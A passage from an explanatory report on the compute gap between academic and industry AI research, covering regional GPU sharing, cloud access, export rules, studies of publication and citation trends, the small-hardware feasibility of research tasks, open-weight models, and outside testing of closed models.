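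Regional sharing could solve some problems that no single university can. If 20 countries together bought 1,024 H200s at $300,000 per eight-GPU server, they would spend about $38 million. If the GPUs were busy 80% of the time, they would provide about 7.2 million GPU-hours a year, enough for more than 700 projects as large as Britain's 10,000-hour Gateway awards. At the earlier cost of $1.61 per hour for a busy H200, each country would pay about $580,000 a year, plus its share of the building and backup power. African governments have discussed such regional centres, and in 2024 a United Nations advisory body proposed a global fund for access to compute. Both are still proposals, and countries would have to agree on where to put the machine and who gets time on it.

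### Remote access or local data centres

A new data centre would be an expensive way to provide the small amount of compute that many projects need. The 1-billion-parameter training run in the earlier cost estimates costs less than $300 in rented compute. Adapting an open-weight model to Swahili or Bengali can cost a similar amount if the dataset is small. A donor could give 5,000 researchers 1,000 H100-hours each per year for about $14 million at Massed Compute's price. Researchers could start within weeks, and the donor could switch to newer chips or other providers as prices changed.

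A single organisation could also pay the cloud bills in dollars for all of them, which would remove the card and currency problems. For most academic work in poorer countries, this looks like the best use of the first few million dollars. It would do little for people who need to train large models or whose data can't leave the country.

The main argument against relying on compute rented from abroad is political. A foreign company can raise its prices or close an account, and a foreign government can order it to do so. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries should pool enough compute to make their dependence reversible, without trying to build every part of the technology themselves. A modest regional machine would serve as a fallback and give local engineers experience that they can't get as customers. It might also keep some talented students from leaving.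 Nicolás Wolovick, who runs one of Argentina's most advanced AI computing centres on ageing chips, told the New York Times that his best students regularly go to the United States or Europe for GPUs.

But local data centres provide less independence than their supporters often suggest. According to the Oxford count, only the United States, China and a few European countries have AI cloud regions run by their own companies, and even most of those regions use Nvidia chips. Liu and Turobov (2026) note in *AI supply chain country report* that hosting a facility, or being home to the company that owns it, is not enough to give a government control. The "sovereign" products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI sell to governments can increase local control over data and computers, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that they often only change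 how a country depends on foreign suppliers.

Under the November 2026 export rule, a Malaysian or Brazilian institution that wants its own advanced GPUs now needs American permission for each shipment, while one that rents from an American cloud company generally doesn't. The countries with the strongest reason to want their own machines may find them the hardest to buy. Older or less powerful chips are easier to obtain and, as a fallback, would still be enough for teaching, for work with sensitive local data and for most experiments that run on four GPUs.

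## What unequal compute does to research

There is strong evidence that companies have taken over building large AI models. It is harder to establish whether the compute gap has made academic research worse or less influential, partly because nobody can count the experiments that researchers never tried.

### Universities after 2012

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined who published 171,394 papers at 57 leading computer science conferences from 2000 to 2019. It used 2012 as the turning point because that year AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs, unexpectedly won an image-recognition contest, and AI researchers soon adopted similar methods. Ten of the conferences were about AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering, where the change had much less effect.

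The statistical method uses those 47 conferences to estimate what would have happened in AI without the change. It identifies the trends they share, finds the mix of trends that best matches each AI conference before 2012, and projects that mix forward. The estimated effect is the actual number of papers minus the projected number.

| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
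| 46 large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

A paper counts for every group that has an author on it, so a joint paper raises several groups' totals. Companies of all kinds gained 41 papers per conference with universities and only 8 on their own. When Ahmed and Wahed divided each paper among its authors, the gains of the large technology companies and the top universities roughly halved, to 22 and 18. Under this count, universities ranked 51–200 also showed a loss.

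Ahmed and Wahed checked the result by repeating the analysis as if the change had come in 2009, and separately as if it had affected software engineering instead of AI. Neither check showed an effect, so something about AI after 2012 probably favoured large companies and top universities.

Whether compute was the cause is less certain. Companies also had more data, and according to research that Ahmed and Wahed cite, large firms hired 180 academics away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. To isolate compute, Ahmed and Wahed used an estimate of how much compute the best-known models of each year had needed. But this number is the same for every university in a given year, so it can't separate compute from anything else that grew during the 2010s. They also found that in abstracts from one large AI conference, large companies and top universities mentioned GPUs more often,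 while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation. Either a lack of chips or a lack of staff trained in the new methods would produce this pattern.

### Who builds the large models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) used data on 650 notable models to track who built those in the top quarter for compute in their time. Academic labs built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s but about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone were building 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies produced 16 on their own and universities produced one.

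Besiroglu and colleagues also compared 25 areas of machine learning, using about 1.2 million publications. From 2012 to 2021, a 10% rise in the use of words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in an area's abstracts was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language processing, the fall was 2.4%. High costs may have driven academics out of these areas, but companies may also have moved in for commercial reasons and brought their large machines.

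Companies now build almost all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which companies built 87, or 91.6%. Five came from companies and universities together, and one from academia alone. The data come from Epoch AI, which calls a model notable if, for example, it advances the state of the art or attracts many citations. The list isn't exhaustive, and a new academic model may need years to collect its citations, so academia's total for 2025 could still rise, but only a very large rise would alter companies' dominance.

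A count of notable models, however, is a poor measure of the rest of AI research. Of the foundation model papers that Hao and colleagues reviewed, academics led 4,851 and companies led 1,425.

### What American researchers said in 2022

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers in the United States about what limited their work, and most didn't name compute as the main limit. The survey ran from late spring to July 2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of those who completed it were academics.

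Ninety per cent of respondents said that specialised knowledge or skills were very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would hire people first and about a fifth would buy compute first. Shortages of compute often changed a study without stopping it. In the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

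Academics and company researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects. But an hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on the newest one, so similar totals don't necessarily mean similar amounts of compute. Academics were also more likely than company researchers to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. Academics who already used a lot of compute were the most worried about future access.

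The researchers had contact details for about 31,000 people. If they invited all of them, fewer than 2% replied, and those who replied may differ from the rest in ways nobody can check.

The answers are probably also out of date. The survey ended four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Foundation models were the subject of 2% of accepted papers in 2022 and 35% in 2024 at the conferences that Hao and colleagues studied, so the areas that need the most compute now have many more researchers. But good open-weight models have become much easier to find, and many projects no longer have to train a large model. The 2022 survey therefore probably understates the problem for people who train large models, but it may still be about right for other researchers.

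Shortages of talent and compute are also connected. Heavy users in the survey were more likely to call compute an important factor in leaving academia. New AI PhDs were about equally likely to choose academia or industry in 2011, but nearly 70% chose industry in 2020, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). Higher pay explains much of this shift. Still, a department that reports a talent shortage may be losing people partly because it lacks chips.

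### Compute, citations and awards

Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of GPUs a paper used and its citations, which is some evidence that compute isn't essential to influential research. The correlation was stronger when they measured the chips' total speed. They also compared accepted and rejected papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The rejected papers had used fewer GPUs on average, but the two distributions were very similar.

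Chen and colleagues' study of language-processing papers gives more precise estimates. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported their hardware, the 20% with the most GPU capacity had 84–90% of the total capacity each year but received 27–32% of the citations. About 14.5% of these high-capacity papers ranked in the top 10% for citations, compared with 9.1% of the others. The others still made up about 72% of the highly cited papers because there were four times as many of them.

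After adjusting for topic, year, conference and team size, Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times as much GPU capacity ranked an average of 3.5 percentile points higher in their field by citations. When they used a different method to rank papers within their field, the difference was only 1.3 points and could have been due to chance. Total capacity had no clear link with awards, but papers with ten times as many GPUs had 1.7 times the odds of winning one.

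Adding GPU capacity to the statistical model explained only another 0.4% of the variation in citation rank. Citations are hard to predict from anything, so this small figure doesn't mean compute is unimportant. In another of the study's estimates, a tenfold increase in capacity is associated with 61% more expected citations. The two results probably differ because a few extremely popular papers used large machines, and such papers raise an average a great deal but barely affect a ranking. More compute doesn't guarantee influence, but it may improve a paper's chance of being cited very heavily.

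### Questions that researchers avoid

These surveys and citation studies mostly describe research that people chose to do. A group with four GPUs can choose a question that needs four over one that needs 400, and publish a good paper. Its hardware then appears to have been sufficient, and its members may truthfully say they never had to abandon a project. But the question that needed 400 GPUs goes unanswered, and no dataset records that loss.

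Some respondents to Gelles and colleagues described choosing projects this way. One deliberately picked work that didn't depend on scarce resources and saw "several lifetimes worth of projects" in those areas, so this researcher may have lost little. Another said that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when a lack of compute prevented more.

Chen and colleagues compare papers on the same topic, so their estimates leave out any effect of compute on the choice of topic. The papers that used the most GPU capacity were on subjects such as AI agents, code models and language modelling, while work on syntax and sentiment analysis generally used less. If a student switches from language modelling to syntax because GPUs are short, a comparison within topics does not capture the switch.

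Selection can also make compute look more beneficial than it is, because well-known researchers win more computing time and their work would be cited anyway. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the earlier citation records of authors and institutions, the estimated benefit fell only slightly, from 3.1 to 2.7 percentile points. They could not control for how good each idea was.

A lottery would provide better evidence, and UKRI already uses one for some middle-tier proposals on Isambard-AI. Comparing what winners and losers publish over the next few years would show how much the extra GPU-hours affected research output, at least for proposals of that quality.

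### What fits on four GPUs

The effect of a shortage depends mainly on the type of research. Theory needs the least compute. Proving that a training method works requires no GPU, and a small experiment to illustrate the proof often fits on one. The table gives estimates of how long other work would take on four H100s if the chips reach 40% of their peak speed in training and 10% when running a finished model. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

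| Type of research | Example | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation with short answers | A 7-billion-parameter model processes 10,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each | 6 minutes |
| Evaluation with long tasks | A 70-billion-parameter model processes 1,000 tasks of a million tokens each | 4 days |
| Interpretability | A 7-billion-parameter model reads a billion tokens while a program records its internal values | 10 hours |
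| Fine-tuning | A 7-billion-parameter model learns from 100 million tokens | 45 minutes |
| Small-scale training | 30 models with 1 billion parameters each learn from 20 billion tokens | 26 days |
| Large-scale training | A 70-billion-parameter model learns from 15 trillion tokens | 125 years |
| Frontier-scale training | One run of 10^26 FLOP | About 2,000 years |

Evaluating a model takes little compute when the answers are short, but testing an AI agent can use thousands of times as many tokens. A group with limited compute may then have to test fewer models or repeat each task fewer times, which makes its results less reliable.

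Interpretability researchers, who study how a model produces its output, are often limited by memory before they are limited by speed. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits takes 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100s. A model with a trillion parameters takes a terabyte even at 8 bits, so it needs at least 13 H100s. Disk space can also be a limit. If one layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, saving them at 16 bits for a billion tokens takes about 8 terabytes.

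Fine-tuning has become much easier because researchers found ways to save memory. QLoRA, a method from the University of Washington, compresses the original model to 4 bits per parameter, then keeps those parameters fixed and trains only a small set of added ones. In 2023 its inventors used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary training of the same model would need more than a terabyte.

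Small-scale training allows careful experiments. With the 30 runs in the table, the group could compare ten versions of a method, each from three random starting points, and so tell a real improvement from luck. It still couldn't test whether the best version works in a 70-billion-parameter model, because that would take a public compute allocation like the one behind Apertus.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

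An open-weight model lets academics skip pre-training. One company pays for the pre-training, and hundreds of research groups can then study or adapt the model. Google's BERT, a language model released in 2018, was an early example. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference that studied BERT or its close relatives, and 65 at the 2021 conference, nearly 3% of that year's papers.

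The practice has since become normal. Meta's Llama models were the most commonly used in the papers that Hao and colleagues reviewed. About half of those papers focused on running finished models, 36% on adapting them, and 13% on pre-training. Only the pre-training papers used significantly more GPUs than the others.

Open-weight models can't replace pre-training in experiments that change the training data, such as Geodesic Research's. Tracing an existing model's bias back to its training text also requires the original data and code. According to Stanford HAI's index, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without training code, and only four had code under an open-source licence.

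Companies also influence what academics study by choosing which models to release. If they stopped releasing good models, many research groups would have to work with older ones or the few that universities and non-profits can afford to train.

### Testing a company's model from outside

Extra GPUs don't help researchers examine a model whose owner keeps its parameters secret. In 2025, the most common way to release a notable model was through an API, which lets other people's programs send questions to the model while it runs on the company's own chips. To study such a model, an outside researcher mainly needs permission, money for fees and some assurance that the model won't change during the study.

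| Question | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model give false or biased answers? | Queries to a fixed version | Fees |
| Can a user get around its safeguards? | Queries, and permission to attack the model | Fees and skilled staff |
| What could it do without its safeguards? | A special version, or the ability to fine-tune it | Fees and security measures |
| How does it produce a particular answer? | Parameters or internal values | GPUs, if the researcher runs the model |
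| Which training data caused a behaviour? | Training data, code and a way to retrain | Possibly a very large training run |

Rare faults are expensive to find, even with full permission. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one out of *n* conversations, a researcher needs about 3*n* conversations. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations takes about 30,000 attempts. At 1,000 tokens each and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that costs $300, and a fault that occurs once in a million conversations costs $30,000 to find. The company can search for such faults in its own users' conversations, which outsiders can't see.

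Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that a company's terms of service can also define which research is allowed and when the company may suspend an account. Researchers may then be legally free to investigate a system but have no practical way to do it. The article is a review and doesn't measure how often this happens.

Besiroglu and colleagues recommend structured access, in which a company lets selected outsiders examine a model under agreed controls. OpenAI and Meta ran such programmes for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, two early large language models. A good programme protects trade secrets and limits misuse while allowing much deeper testing than a public API. But if the company alone chooses the researchers, it can leave out its harshest critics. Besiroglu and colleagues also suggest independent auditors, who would check developers' claims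 about safety, privacy and fairness.

Companies test their own models too, and they know far more about them than any outsider, but they have less reason to publish embarrassing results. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues published a paper on the risks of large language models, and one of its Google authors reportedly lost her job over it. Academics, especially those with tenure, are better protected from such pressure.

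There is some evidence that companies share less of their work. Besiroglu and colleagues checked 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models and estimated that all-academic teams released their code 81% of the time, compared with about 49% for all-industry teams. With so few papers, the true difference could be very small or much larger. More recently, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University.

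For many safety questions, a university would gain more from a legal right to test companies' models and a modest budget for usage fees than from another hundred GPUs. Chips become more important once a company provides a model's parameters, or when researchers want to retrain a model and find out why it behaves as it does.

### Whether good research needs industrial compute

Some researchers and policy experts think universities need much larger computers to remain relevant. Stanford HAI's 2024 brief says that no university can build a frontier system as good as a company's. It estimates that Google spent less than $1,000 to train its first transformer in 2017 and almost $200 million on computing for Gemini Ultra in 2023. The best evidence that universities need larger computers is that some methods, including safety methods, work in small models but fail in large ones.

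Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s could train a 1-billion-parameter model in a few weeks, and many useful experiments are smaller still. The brief therefore overstates the problem when it says that academics without adequate computing can't complete even basic projects that involve building small foundation models.

Others believe that limited resources push researchers towards better ideas. They can point to AlexNet, which a University of Toronto team trained on two gaming GPUs, and to QLoRA. A more recent example is OLMo 3.1 Think 32B from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Stanford HAI's index reports that it matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its developers carefully selected and cleaned its training data. However, even this model needed far more compute than a typical academic group has. Training 32 billion parameters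 on just one trillion tokens would take four H100s almost four years.

People remember the ideas that worked and never hear about those that a shortage of chips prevented, so success stories can't show that scarcity caused the good ideas. Companies with plenty of compute also look for ways to save it. The citation data are better evidence, since most highly cited language-processing papers came from outside the fifth with the most GPU capacity. They support the claim that good work is possible with modest hardware, but don't show that modest hardware makes the work better.

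Researchers can partly make up for having less compute by training the same design at several small sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The curve often predicts a larger model's average error quite well, but is less reliable for particular abilities, such as solving long mathematical problems. A group that publishes such a prediction needs someone with more compute to test it.

Conferences can make research that uses little compute easier to publish. *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem* proposes giving it separate benchmark tracks and requiring every paper to include a simple comparison that small labs can run. COLM, a conference on language models, already asks reviewers to remember that most researchers lack large machines. In guidance that Hao and colleagues reproduce, COLM acknowledges that some small-scale findings will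 not hold in larger models, but asks reviewers to take a chance on them.
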